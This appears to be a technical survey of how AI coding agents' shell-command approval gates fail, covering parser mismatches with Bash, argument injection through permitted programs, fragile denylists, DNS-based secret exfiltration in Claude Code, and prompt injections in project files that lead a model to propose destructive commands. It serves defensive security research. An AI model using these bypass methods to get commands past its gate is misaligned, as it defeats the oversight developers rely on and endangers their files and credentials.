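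The benefit of a tree also depends on how the gate uses it. OpenCode builds one, but according to Adversa AI it then compares the raw text of each node with patterns, so it still has the problem with alternative spellings. And a syntax tree shows the command before expansion, so the gate can see that `$DOCS` is a variable but not that it holds two filenames.

Continue's developers wrote their own parser on top of a tokenizer. A hand-written parser also doesn't account for expansion, and it adds its developers' mistakes about Bash's grammar. Its advantage is that the developers decide how it handles constructs they did not plan for.

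### What the gates got wrong

For *ParseGap*, Li combined features of Bash's grammar into 420 test commands, of which 405 had a prohibited effect when Bash ran them. The table gives the share of those 405 that each gate allowed under the read-only policy. The last two columns come from a separate set of ordinary commands, of which 161 only read data and should run without a prompt, while 316 do more than read, so the policy should stop them.

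| Agent | Parser | Prohibited syntax cases allowed (of 405) | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | Syntax tree | 1.5% | 17.4% | 2 |
| Codex CLI | Syntax tree | 3.0% | 23.0% | 2 |
| Continue | Hand-written | 3.7% | 11.2% | 18 |
| OpenCode | Syntax tree | 3.7% | 2.5% | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | Syntax tree | 4.0% | 3.7% | 39 |
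| Cline | Text patterns | 44.0% | 0% | 219 |
| Qwen Code | Syntax tree | 54.6% | 1.9% | 53 |
| Roo Code | Tokenizer | 55.8% | 2.5% | 12 |

Cline's last two figures are not comparable with the others, because Li could not configure its check to match the policy.

The syntax cases test the parser, but the rates include all failures, not just parsing failures. Some agents' rules, for example, do not guard against a command that redirects its output into a file. Still, the gates that use syntax trees or a purpose-built parser did much better than those that use text patterns or a tokenizer, with one large exception.

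Qwen Code uses the same parsing library as Mistral Vibe but allowed about 36 times as many cases. The main problem came after parsing. The gate detected nested commands correctly and returned "ask", but a later stage changed this to "allow" if the user had a rule allowing the outer command. Li attributes Qwen Code's high rates in two other sets of tests to this fault, and it probably explains most of the high rate here too.

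Across all the tests, Li found 15 defects in how the gates enforce their rules. Seven are parser faults, and Li describes six of them. Two are in Roo Code, which rewrites parts of the text before checking it, a method that works only if the rewritten line still contains the same commands. Cline masks parts of the text before applying its patterns, which can hide something that Bash will act on. Continue can treat another part of the line as the program's name. Gemini CLI compares its denylist with words before Bash expands them, a fault that doesn't fit neatly into Li's definition of a parse divergence.

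The sixth defect is in tree-sitter-bash, the library's grammar for Bash, and affects both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. For certain input, the parser treats a second command as part of the first command's arguments, so the syntax tree contains one harmless command while Bash runs two. Li reported the defect to the library's maintainers.

Mistral Vibe has a denylist, special checks for 15 programs and a check for paths outside the workspace. None of them examined the hidden command because the tree had no node for it. Gemini CLI's explicit deny rules failed for the same reason. In Li's trials of the complete products, the defect let a prohibited command through both gates with each of the two models.

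Mistral Vibe nevertheless has the lowest rate in the table. The rate is a share of Li's test commands, and an attacker needs only one reliable fault. A low rate does suggest that new faults will be harder to find. It also gives some idea of how often a model will bypass the gate by accident, although Li built the test commands systematically rather than sampling them from real work.

### What GuardFall adds

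Adversa AI, a security company, surveyed Hermes and ten other popular open-source agents. For each agent with a command check, Adversa called the checking code directly with commands designed to bypass it. It then attacked the working products, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and a marker file to show whether a destructive command had taken effect.

The survey's headline result is that ten of the eleven agents failed. Only half of those ten failed because a check misread or misjudged a command:

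| What the agent relied on | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns matched against raw text | Hermes, OpenCode, Goose | Nearly all the bypass cases passed, including 16 of 16 in OpenCode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
| A tokenizer | Cline (optional check), Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 passed |
| The user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No check on the command itself |
| A container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected by default, but not in the documented local mode |
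| Tokens, substitutions and escalation | Continue | 0 of 21 passed |

Many of the bypass cases exploit differences between a command's text and what Bash expands it to. The gates missed commands in which the program's name was broken up, the spaces between words were written as something else, or Bash had to compute the program's name. Other cases involve no misreading. Some pass encoded text through a pipeline of programs that are each ordinary, and others use permitted programs with destructive options.

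The attacks on the working products also succeeded only if the user had turned on automatic execution or switched a containerized agent to local mode, and if the model proposed the destructive command. Sonnet reliably refused a direct request to run the command, but proposed it when it appeared as a routine step in a project file or a tool's output.

All 16 of Adversa AI's cases got past OpenCode, but OpenCode allowed only 3.7% of Li's syntax cases. The versions tested were several months apart, but the difference in rules probably matters more. Adversa AI aimed its cases at lists of dangerous patterns, while Li's main policy was an allowlist. If a gate fails to recognize a disguised program name, the name matches nothing on either kind of list, so the command runs under a denylist but escalates under an allowlist.

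Cline provides a cleaner comparison because Adversa AI tested its tokenizing check twice with the same 13 cases. Two got through when the user had configured both an allowlist and a denylist, and eight got through with only a denylist. Li found a similar difference using 968 adversarial commands. OpenCode allowed 9.3% of them under the read-only policy and 36.4% under a policy built around deny rules. Gemini CLI allowed 4.2% and 22.3%, respectively. Part of the increase comes from the second policy's broader permissions.

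Continue checks a command in five steps. It splits the line into tokens. If any token contains a variable, it escalates the whole command, so it would ask the user about `wc -w $DOCS`. It extracts the commands inside substitutions and treats the outer command at least as strictly as the inner one. It escalates any pipeline that feeds a shell or another interpreter. Finally, it blocks commands that match a list of destructive patterns, even if the user's own rules permit them.

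Adversa AI calls Continue's guard the only correctly implemented one in its survey. In Li's later tests, however, Continue allowed 15 of the 405 syntax cases and two of 33 replayed attacks from published advisories, and one of the seven parser faults is in its code. These results are compatible because Adversa AI tested only 21 cases. If those had been a random sample of Li's 405, a gate that allows 3.7% would still have stopped all 21 about 45% of the time. Adversa AI also acknowledged that the guard still allowed some substitutions inside quoted arguments and many destructive options.

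The design is still among the better ones in both studies, but developers should be cautious about copying the code. Li reports that the maintainers of Continue and Roo Code had archived both projects before the disclosure, so the faults may never be fixed.

### The same problem in networks and certificates

Security researchers knew about parser differentials long before coding agents existed. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied intrusion detection systems, which copy the traffic on a network and search it for signs of known attacks. These systems have to predict what the destination computer will do with each packet of data, but they often lack the necessary information, such as whether the destination's operating system will discard the packet or whether the computer has run out of memory.

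Ptacek and Newsham showed how an attacker could exploit a monitor's wrong predictions. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the destination discards, and the extra characters break up the pattern the monitor is searching for. In an evasion attack, the destination accepts data that the monitor misses. All four commercial systems they tested were vulnerable to both.

The defect in tree-sitter-bash resembles evasion because Bash runs a command that the gate's parser missed. The destination's free memory is like the variable `DOCS` in the first example, since both affect the outcome but neither appears in the packet or command text being checked. A command gate is in a better position than a network monitor because it can hold a command until it has decided whether to allow it, and because the harness can choose which shell to start and which variables to give it.

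Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) generalized the problem in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. They treated everything a program accepts as a formal language with a grammar, an approach they and others developed under the name language-theoretic security. They searched for vulnerabilities by giving two programs the same input and comparing the parse trees.

Some of the flaws they found involved the certificates that tell a browser which website it has reached. A certificate authority read a site's whole name, including a special character in the middle, and correctly concluded that the name belonged to the applicant's own domain. Some browsers treated that character as the end of the name, so they read only the first part. That part could be the address of a bank or a payment service, and the browser would then trust the applicant's site as if it were the real one.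 Each program followed a consistent rule, but the two rules produced different names from the same certificate.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, describes a similar flaw in Android. One component verified the signature on an app package and another installed the app. Because the two interpreted the package file differently, an attacker could make the phone verify one set of contents and install another.

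Theory limits how far testing or proof can remove such differences. Context-free grammars can describe nesting, such as brackets within brackets. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of these grammars, whether they describe the same language, although one exists for a simpler subclass, the deterministic context-free grammars. The theorem does not rule out writing a correct Bash parser or proving that two particular parsers agree. But developers cannot count on a general tool to certify the match, which leaves them with tests like Li's.

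Sassaman and colleagues argued that the more elaborately a monitor imitates the program it protects, the harder it is to verify, so "more powerful" maps to "less reliable". Li's table suggests that this is too strong for command gates, since most gates that use syntax trees did far better than those that use text patterns. But Sassaman and colleagues concede that a monitor may at first do better against well-known attacks. The lasting problem is attacks that nobody has tested yet, such as the hidden command in tree-sitter-bash before Li found it.

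One way to avoid disagreement is to use the same parser for checking and execution. Android's developers eventually did this. Dejector, a tool that checks database queries, likewise uses PostgreSQL's own parser, but it then depends on one exact version of that parser. A gate that used Bash's parser would apply the same grammar as Bash but would still not have the results of expansion. A more radical option is to execute the parse that the gate has checked, without parsing the command again.

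### Refusing what the gate does not understand

As another remedy, Momot and colleagues recommend that a program define its valid input with a simple, explicit grammar and reject everything else without trying to repair it. They estimate that designs following their principles would have prevented 35 of the 47 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016.

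A command gate can accept only a small part of Bash that it parses reliably and escalate any command that uses anything else. This design is called fail-closed. Ptacek and Newsham illustrate the term with a firewall that blocks all traffic when it crashes, whereas a fail-open firewall lets everything through. Codex CLI fails closed by parsing only plain words joined by a few common operators. Adversa AI also saw this approach work in Cline and Roo Code, which both refused a command when their tokenizer reported an error on an unusual Bash feature.

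A fail-closed gate helps only if it detects that it has failed to interpret something. With the tree-sitter-bash defect, the tree appeared to contain an ordinary command with ordinary arguments, so nothing in it triggered escalation.

The drawback is more prompts. In Li's table, three agents escalated more than a tenth of the harmless commands. Of the 316 commands that they should have stopped, Codex CLI and Mistral Vibe each wrongly allowed 2, and Continue allowed 18. The four others with a comparable policy rarely interrupted harmless work but wrongly allowed between 12 and 53. The relationship is loose, since Roo Code, one of those four, allowed fewer than Continue did. OpenCode and Gemini CLI handled the syntax cases well but did badly on ordinary commands.

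Some confirmation prompts are hard to justify to a user. Continue escalates any command that mentions `$HOME`, the user's home directory, because it treats every variable as a possible disguise. Adversa AI estimates that a developer has to confirm several harmless commands per session. The number may be higher in practice. When Li replayed 60 recorded agent sessions, Continue escalated 384 of the 564 steps that only read data (68%), or about six per session. It escalated only 11% of the commands on Li's prepared list of harmless commands, so tests on such lists may badly underestimate how often developers have to confirm harmless commands.

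Extra prompts also add to approval fatigue. If every command the checker can't interpret goes to a person for approval, that person may have stopped reading the prompts by the time one of the few dangerous commands appears.

Without a reviewer, the verdict "ask" may offer no protection. Adversa AI tested Continue with 24 destructive commands. In its default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all of them. The command-line version's automatic mode uses the same parser and rules but treats "ask" as "allow", so 18 of the commands ran or would have run. The other six were on the list of commands that Continue always blocks. A developer who wants an unattended agent to fail closed has to make the harness treat "ask" as "deny", and accept that some legitimate jobs will stop halfway.

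## Why can a correctly read and permitted command still do harm?

The program `uniq` removes repeated neighbouring lines from a text. An agent could use it to tidy a list of names:

`uniq names.txt unique-names.txt`

The line has no variables, substitutions or redirections, so even a crude gate should split it as Bash does, into one command with two arguments. The gate's parse then matches the argument vector that reaches the kernel:

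`["uniq", "names.txt", "unique-names.txt"]`

According to the POSIX manual page that Arch Linux reproduces, `uniq` reads the file given as its first operand and writes to the file given as its second. If `unique-names.txt` already exists, `uniq` replaces its contents. A gate that allows `uniq` as a harmless inspection tool therefore also lets it overwrite any file the user can change.

Li gave the eight agents a `uniq` command whose output file lay outside the workspace. Under the read-only policy, Continue and Mistral Vibe escalated it, and the other six allowed it. Mistral Vibe caught it because it checks for paths outside the workspace, but this kind of check does not protect files inside the project.

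The six agents that allowed the command did so because their rule permits a program by name, although the policy is about what the program does. Each component worked correctly. The gate matched an allowed name, Bash passed on the right strings, and `uniq` followed its published interface.

### What an inspection tool can do

Other programs on the read-only allowlist can write files. `sort` and the Git subcommands that display changes have an option for naming an output file. This is useful because it lets `sort` safely write the result back to its input file, whereas with an ordinary redirection Bash would empty the file before `sort` could read it.

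Some permitted commands can launch a second program through their options or arguments. The search tool ripgrep can run a program of the user's choice on each file before searching it, which helps with formats such as PDF. `sort` can use an outside program to compress its temporary files. `sed` edits text according to a short script, and that script can include an instruction that runs a shell command. Because this instruction sits inside a quoted argument, a gate may treat it as plain data.

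A command line can also begin with an environment variable that applies only to that command:

`LC_ALL=C sort names.txt`

This harmless setting makes `sort` order the lines by character code instead of by the rules of the user's language. Other variables make a program write a log to a chosen file or load extra options from one, so a dangerous option need not appear on the command line at all. (Variables that stay set for later commands are harder still to check, because the setting and its effect reach the gate at different times.)

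To test these features, Li wrote 57 commands based on the programs' manual pages, using only programs from the read-only allowlist. Fifty-five had a prohibited effect, and 18 of those launched another program.

| Agent | Prohibited cases allowed (of 55) | Allowed cases that launched a program (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 9 | Not reported |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 7 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 10 |
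| OpenCode | 41 | 10 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 10 |
| Cline | 44 | 16 |
| Qwen Code | 47 | 12 |

A good parser made surprisingly little difference in these 55 cases. Codex CLI allowed 71% of them, compared with only 3.0% of the syntax cases. OpenCode and Gemini CLI, which build syntax trees, did no better here than Roo Code, whose tokenizer allowed more than half of the syntax cases. An early version of Li's replacement gate, which had no rules about individual programs' arguments, allowed 32 of the 55.

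Mistral Vibe's developers had anticipated the problem and written checks for known dangerous arguments to 15 programs, but 20 cases still got through. Some involved `sed` scripts or ripgrep's option for running another program, both of which the manuals document.

Continue did best, perhaps partly because it is cautious in general. It escalated most of the read-only steps in Li's replayed sessions. But caution alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI both escalated more of the commands on Li's prepared list of harmless ones than Continue did, yet allowed more of the harmful cases here.

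As with the syntax cases, these rates don't estimate how often an agent will cause such harm in ordinary work.

### When a user's rule answers the wrong question

Qwen Code had the worst result in the table. It is also the agent in which a user's allow rule can override the gate's "ask" verdict on a nested command. According to Li, the stage that applies the user's rules protects only "deny" verdicts and treats "ask" as a default that the user may replace.

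A developer who writes an allow rule for `grep` usually wants to stop being asked about `grep`. But a command nested in the same line runs a different program, which the rule doesn't mention. By applying the rule to the whole line, the gate allows both programs without asking.

In the two sets of attacks where Li blames this fault, the gate allowed 21 of 33 attacks replayed from published advisories and 43% of 968 adversarial commands. To fix it, the gate needs to make each check separately, so that a rule about the outer command decides only whether that program may run.

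Qwen Code also has one of the better ideas in the study, which is to apply rules about editing files to shell commands. In Li's trials of the complete agents, such a rule stopped a `sort` command that named an output file. A developer who forbids edits presumably wants to protect the files, whichever program writes to them. The check did not cover all such cases, as the 47 in the table show.

### Two flaws in Claude Code's list of safe commands

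Anthropic has already had to fix this kind of rule in Claude Code, which Li did not test. Early versions ran certain commands without asking, including `ping`, `nslookup`, `host` and `dig`, which look up names on the internet. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a security researcher's account from 2025, explains why this was unsafe. Looking up a name can send it to a server run by the owner of its domain. If an agent puts a secret into the name, that owner receives it.

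An injected instruction could therefore make Claude Code read an access key from a project file and send it out without a prompt. The lookup tools needed no unusual options to do this. They were on the list of commands allowed to run without a prompt because they change nothing on the developer's machine, but whoever wrote the list had apparently not considered what the tools send elsewhere. The researcher found the gap by giving the list to Claude and asking it for a bypass.

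The researcher proposed taking the four programs off the list. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and reported a fix on 6 June. NVD's official record, *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, lists 1.0.4 as the first safe version and attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

A later flaw, CVE-2025-66032, concerned the arguments of programs that stayed on the list. Claude Code allowed read-only programs such as `echo`, `man`, `sed` and `sort`, and guarded many of them with regular expressions that excluded known dangerous options. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, a security engineer's report, describes eight ways past these checks. They rest on six mistaken assumptions:

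| What the checks assumed | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|
| The patterns cover every dangerous option | `man` and `sort` had other options that start a program, and `history`, a command built into Bash, could write to a file |
| An option has only one spelling | Git accepts a shortened form of a long option's name |
| A quoted argument is only data | A `sed` script can run a shell command |
| Every option takes a value | Some options of `xargs`, which starts another program, take none, so the word after them becomes the program to start |
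| Text without spaces is a single argument | Bash can expand a variable into a space and split the text, which gave ripgrep an extra option |
| Blocking the usual notation for command substitution blocks command substitution | Another form of variable expansion can also run a command |

Knowing a command's options may not be enough to catch a dangerous command, and the reasons vary. A developer could know every option of `git` and still miss the rule about shortened names, because the rule is part of Git's option parser, not of any one option. A careful list of ripgrep's options would not have helped, because the dangerous option appeared only after Bash had expanded the line.

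The public advisory describes the flaw more narrowly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) both attribute it to errors in parsing short options and the variable that holds Bash's word separators. That explanation fits the `xargs` and ripgrep cases, but RyotaK assigns the CVE number to all eight cases. Someone who read only the advisory could easily conclude that Anthropic had fixed a parser, when some of the attacks involved no misreading of the command's structure.

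GitLab rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and notes that exploiting it reliably requires a way to put untrusted text into Claude Code's context. Version 1.0.93 fixed it. According to RyotaK, Anthropic introduced rules for what may run instead of adding the missing options to its patterns. That was sensible, given how many unrelated assumptions had failed at once. It is less clear how well the new rules work, because the studies discussed so far include no comparable independent test of them.

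### Argument injection without a shell

Argument injection is the misuse of a permitted program through its own options or operands, without adding another command. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists it separately, as *CWE-88*. According to the entry's definition, which the University of Bamberg's *CWE-88* reproduces, developers who have ruled out extra commands may feel especially safe and assume that the program will process only the options they had in mind.

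Some agent developers made this assumption. In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, which reports successful attacks on three popular agents. The company withheld their names because the vendors had not finished dealing with the flaws. In most of the systems it had examined, the harness started programs directly instead of passing text to a shell, so pipes, command substitutions and joined commands had no effect. The attacks still worked, and each took a single prompt.

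One agent could run unit tests without approval, including Go tests. Go's test command has an option that runs the tests through another program. An attacker described using this option as the team's normal practice, and the agent then started a shell and a download tool, neither of which was on its list of safe commands.

Another agent had stricter rules. Its developers had filtered out well-known options for launching programs, and it asked before creating files. But they had left the arguments of a Git subcommand and of ripgrep unrestricted, and the attack used Git to write a file and ripgrep to execute it. A check for commands that launch programs would have missed the Git command, which only wrote text.

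In the remaining agent, the model filled in a form for a file search instead of writing a command, and the harness built the argument vector from the form. This design, the facade pattern, gives developers one place to validate the input, but here they added the search text to the vector without checking how it began. When the text started with a hyphen, the search program `fd` treated it as an option and ran another program. The model may well have filled in the form as an ordinary search for an oddly named file.

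There is a simple defence for this last case. Most command-line programs treat a pair of hyphens as the end of their options, so a harness can put one in front of any text it did not write itself:

`["rg", "-F", "--", search_text, "."]`

Ripgrep will search for whatever `search_text` contains. But the separator only protects values in places the harness has chosen, so it would not have stopped the other two attacks, in which the model supplied the options. It also doesn't stop `uniq` from writing to a file, because `uniq` takes its output file as an ordinary operand, which needs no hyphen.

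Trail of Bits recommends a sandbox as the main protection. Where a developer can't use one, it prefers the facade pattern with separators to a list of safe commands. It considers such a list fundamentally flawed without a sandbox, because programs like `find`, `grep` and `git` have too many combinations of options to filter. Its examples demonstrate the flaw in three products, but we can't infer how common it is from cases an audit company selected.

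### Can a denylist ever be complete?

Chen and Lin measured how well developers block dangerous programs one by one, which resembles blocking dangerous options one by one. Their study starts with formal definitions because a denylist shows which commands its author blocked, but not what the author wanted to prevent.

Let C be the set of commands on a machine and A the set of possible argument strings. A deny rule for a command with *n* arguments is a function

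r : C × Aⁿ → {true, false}

Here "true" means that the rule blocks the command. An operation is a change in the state of the machine, for instance the deletion of a particular file. Formally, it is a function from states to states:

o : S → S

A command performs *o* if running it in a state *s* leaves the machine in the state *o*(*s*). Many different commands can perform the same operation. If a denylist L blocks at least one of them, Chen and Lin say that L blocks the operation. L blocks it fully only if

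for every command *c* with arguments *a* that performs *o*, L blocks (*c*, *a*)

If L blocks one such command and misses another, it blocks the operation incompletely, and the denylist is fragile. (The printed formula for full blocking contains a stray negation, but the text around it makes the meaning clear.)

In one example, the developers of an open-source project wanted to keep Claude Code away from `.env` files, which often hold passwords and access keys. Their six rules blocked common programs for viewing or searching text, such as `cat` and `grep`. The developers forgot that programs for copying or comparing files can also print a file's contents, without any bug or obscure trick.

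To look for such gaps on a large scale, Chen and Lin built a system called ShellSieve. It covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. For each command on a Debian Linux machine, and for each command named in a denylist, the system works in three stages:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the command's documentation and proposes arguments with which it might perform one of the seven operations. It may not combine the command with others.
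2. ShellSieve runs the proposal in a sandbox with specially prepared files. For reading, it puts a unique marker in a file and checks whether the marker appears in the output. For deletion, it checks whether the file has gone.
3. If the test fails, the model sees the error and can revise its proposal, up to five times.

ShellSieve then compares the results to find gaps in a denylist, which are commands the list allows even though they can perform an operation it blocks in another form. The model's first-stage output may include fabrications, but the test run filters these out, so every reported gap is based on a command that worked. The whole experiment took three hours and cost $25, which an attacker could also afford.

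The denylists came from public GitHub projects. The abstract, the table of projects and the conclusion give their number as 1,709, which matches the sum of the counts for the three agents (1,000 for Claude Code, 136 for Codex and 573 for OpenCode). The introduction once gives 1,731, which is probably left over from an earlier draft. The lists contain 13,332 rules in total.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the operation. Each percentage is calculated only from lists that block the operation in some form, so a list that ignores file permissions isn't counted as fragile for that operation. Some rates were lower among projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, but none fell below about 44% in any group. There were only eleven such projects, too few to tell whether more prominent developers write better lists.

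These percentages probably overstate how often developers failed to block what they meant to block. Suppose a developer denies `curl`, a download tool, to keep the agent off the network. `curl` can save what it downloads, so under the definition this developer has blocked one way of creating files. Every other program that creates files then counts as a gap, although the developer may never have wanted to block them. Chen and Lin argue that people keep their denylists short and block only what they mean to block, but this seems to assume too much when the blocked program has many uses.

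In other respects, the study understates the problem. ShellSieve can find only commands that the model generates, and it leaves out network operations such as uploading a stolen key. The rule against combining commands also excludes harmful combinations.

For each operation, Chen and Lin also counted the bypasses that a developer would have to add to a fragile list to close it:

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
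|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The often-quoted average of 217 additions applies only to reading. To fully block every operation it already partly blocks, a list needs 180 additions on average and up to 603. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because another comparison in the paper covers only 144 commands in total, and the paper doesn't explain how this fits with more than 200 bypasses for reading alone. But even if the true number were much lower, most developers wouldn't want to write that many additions.

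The first row also supports the doubt about intentions. A blocklist that misses at least 200 ways to read files may not have been meant to stop the agent from reading them. An agent that can't read files is of little use to a programmer anyway.

Less widely installed commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, except among commands used for deletion. This fits the explanation that people block the commands they know. Commands that perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for those that perform only one. Chen and Lin conclude that people who write the lists deliberately leave versatile commands off to keep them available for harmless work. They may be right, but a command that can perform more operations also has more chances to get past a list, so the difference could arise unintentionally.

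The purpose of many of the missing commands was not obscure. Among commands whose short community help page mentions reading files, 45.0% were confirmed bypasses for reading, compared with 15.3% of the rest. A developer could find quite a few of the gaps in an afternoon using only these pages.

Professional developers also overlook commands. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, including shells and language interpreters, and sends them to the classifier even if the user has allowed them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell. A user who had written an allow rule for that program would have unknowingly let it bypass the classifier. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when the paper appeared.

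A denylist can fully cover one narrow operation if the machine's software never changes. For file permissions, three more entries might be enough. But installing another program can open a new gap, and a general-purpose interpreter such as Python can perform all seven operations. To block deletion fully, a developer would have to deny Python too, and the denylist would then block much of what the agent needs for its work.

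Denylists are still useful. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, they stopped nearly all the planted attacks, though those attacks were not adapted to evade them. A model that misunderstands its task or goes beyond it is also likely to try the most familiar command first, and a short list of familiar commands will catch it.

### Describing what may run

Alternatively, the developer can specify the acceptable options, values and number of operands for each permitted program, and have the gate escalate everything else. For `uniq`, allowing at most one operand is enough to prevent the write in the opening example.

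A little set notation makes the difference from blocking bad options precise. Let V be all the argument vectors that a user could give to a program, and S the safe ones, whose effects the policy permits. If a gate blocks a set D of bad vectors, it protects the user only if

V ∖ D ⊆ S

so D has to contain every unsafe vector. If the gate instead permits a set P and nothing else, the condition is

P ⊆ S

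With the first method, a forgotten option leaves a security hole that nobody notices until someone exploits it. With the second, it causes an unnecessary prompt, which the user notices at once and may complain about to the developers. When a new version of the program adds an option, V grows, so the first condition can fail even though the gate hasn't changed. The second condition still holds as long as the old options keep their meaning.

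This difference also explains why RyotaK recommends allowlists while Trail of Bits calls them flawed. Trail of Bits is criticizing lists of program names, which permit all of V, while RyotaK is comparing allowlists with patterns that block bad arguments. Both argue against letting a program run with any argument that nobody has thought to forbid.

Rules that list what is permitted can also be wrong. Claude Code's old pattern for `xargs` was partly a rule of this kind, since it let `xargs` run only six harmless programs. It failed because it treated the wrong word as the program. To apply any such rule, a gate has to know which options take a value, whether the program accepts shortened option names and where the options end. In effect, it needs a small parser for every program it permits, and each of these parsers can disagree with the program's own.

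Such mistakes are at least easier to test for than forgotten dangers. Li audited the specifications in ShellPlan, the replacement gate, and at first found nine cases where a specification and the real program disagreed about whether an option took a value. The final audit covered 1,213 options and found no disagreements. But it applied only to particular Linux versions of the programs, and a program with the same name can have different options on a Mac. Someone also has to repeat the audit when the software changes.

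Blocking bad options takes less work at first, since a developer can write a pattern for one known danger in a few minutes, but the developer must then keep up with every new option and every newly discovered misuse of an old one. A positive specification takes longer to write, and a developer has to extend it whenever users need something it leaves out. In Li's replayed sessions, ShellPlan escalated 221 read-only steps, 68 of them because it had no specification for `nl`, a program that numbers the lines of a file. Such gaps are a nuisance, but users can report them and developers can fix them without an attack happening first.

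Specifications work well for programs that do one thing, such as counting lines or sorting, but less well when an argument is itself a small program, as with `sed`. To judge a `sed` script, a gate has to understand the script's language or rely on `sed`'s restricted mode. With Git, a repository's own configuration can make a harmless-looking subcommand start another program, so the gate has to inspect the configuration as well as the arguments.

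Restricting the arguments is not enough to make some useful commands safe. A test runner executes the project's own code, and an agent that can edit files may have just changed that code. A rule can block the `go test` option used to start an unexpected program in the first attack that Trail of Bits describes, but the tests could start the same program themselves. If a developer wants an agent to run tests without asking, the only remaining protection is to limit what the test process can access.

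## What can go wrong when the program is started?

Besides receiving an argument vector, a new process on Linux or macOS normally runs under the same user account as the program that started it. If a developer launches an agent from a terminal, the agent and every program it starts can usually read, change and delete whatever the developer can.

Take `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. Neither of its two words refers to a secret, but the process receives all of this:

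| What the process inherits | Why it needs it | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user account | To read the project's files | Test code can also read private keys in the home directory |
| Environment variables | To find programs and settings | Some hold access tokens |
| The working directory | To interpret relative filenames | The same command can change different files in another directory |
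| Open files and connections | To return its output through a pipe | It may keep access to a file that it could not open itself |
| Access to stored logins | To download private packages | Test code can log in to the same services |

The harness can pass the child a short list of environment variables instead of all of them, and close files that the child doesn't need. In one of Li's experiments, a new worker ran each command in a cleaned environment, under an account with very few privileges. This is somewhat less convenient, because a command that needs a token will fail until someone supplies it.

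A relative filename such as `build` refers to a different object in each working directory, so a gate that checks paths has to resolve them against the directory the command will use. In the 12 OpenHands sessions that Li replayed, all 345 commands first changed to the project directory, which is a sensible precaution.

The credentials a program inherits can be worth more to an attacker than anything in the project. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) warns that automated build jobs often have access to deployment keys, cloud secrets or a GitHub token with write permission. If a script steals such a token, the attacker can keep using it from another machine after the job ends.

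### From a program's name to a file

When Bash looks up a program's name on the search path, which the variable `PATH` holds, it starts the first suitable file it finds. A developer can list the candidates with this harmless command:

`type -a git`

A machine may well have two copies of Git, one from the operating system and one the developer installed, which is usually harmless. But if a directory inside the workspace came first in `PATH`, a repository file named `git` in that directory would run instead of either copy. An allow rule for `git` would still match, because it compares only the name.

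Using a full path such as `/usr/bin/git` avoids the search for that program. Git may then look up other programs by name, such as the pager for long output, so the harness should also control `PATH`. Li's replacement gate, ShellPlan, finds the program's file before starting it and refuses to run it if the file is inside the workspace.

### Timeouts and leftover processes

Some commands never finish. `tail -F` prints new lines as they appear in a file, and in one of Li's tests it ran until the time limit under both Bash and ShellPlan. A development server also keeps running until someone stops it. Without a time limit, an unattended agent may wait indefinitely.

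To stop a command fully, the harness must stop every process the command started. Bash may have started a test runner, which in turn started several workers. If the harness kills only Bash, the others can keep running with their credentials and open files. They may change files after the agent has reported failure, or occupy a network port that the next attempt needs. A surviving process can also keep the output pipe open, so a harness that waits for the output to end will hang even though Bash has exited.

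The usual remedy on Linux is to put the command in its own process group and send the stop signal to the whole group. A program can leave the group by starting a new one, as many background services do. Shutting down a whole container is more reliable because the kernel stops every process in it.

A timeout can also cause damage by interrupting a database migration or leaving a lock file that blocks the next Git command. A good harness therefore gives a program a few seconds to clean up before killing it. It also reports the timeout to the model as a distinct result, because a model that receives only a general error may run the command again.

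### Starting a program with or without a shell

Suppose a harness, written in Python, wants to count the words in a file. The variable `name` holds the filename. Here are two ways to start `wc`:

`subprocess.run(["wc", "-w", name])`

`subprocess.run(f"wc -w {name}", shell=True)`

If the file is named `release notes.txt`, the first line passes the name to `wc` as one string. The second inserts the name into a command line and passes that to a shell, which splits it at the space, so `wc` tries to open two files, `release` and `notes.txt`. That error is only a nuisance, but a filename can also contain characters that the shell treats as operators, which lets whoever chose the filename write part of the command.

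All eight agents that Li tested use a shell, but most of the systems that Trail of Bits tested did not. These findings may not conflict, because the samples are quite different. Li tested named coding agents in late 2026 and left out closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking. Trail of Bits wrote a year earlier about systems it had encountered in its audits and did not say how many there were. One of those systems accepted a command as a list of separate words, so there was no command line for a shell to split.

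Neither sample shows which method is more common in the industry. Disabling the shell also leaves argument injection possible, as the audits demonstrated.

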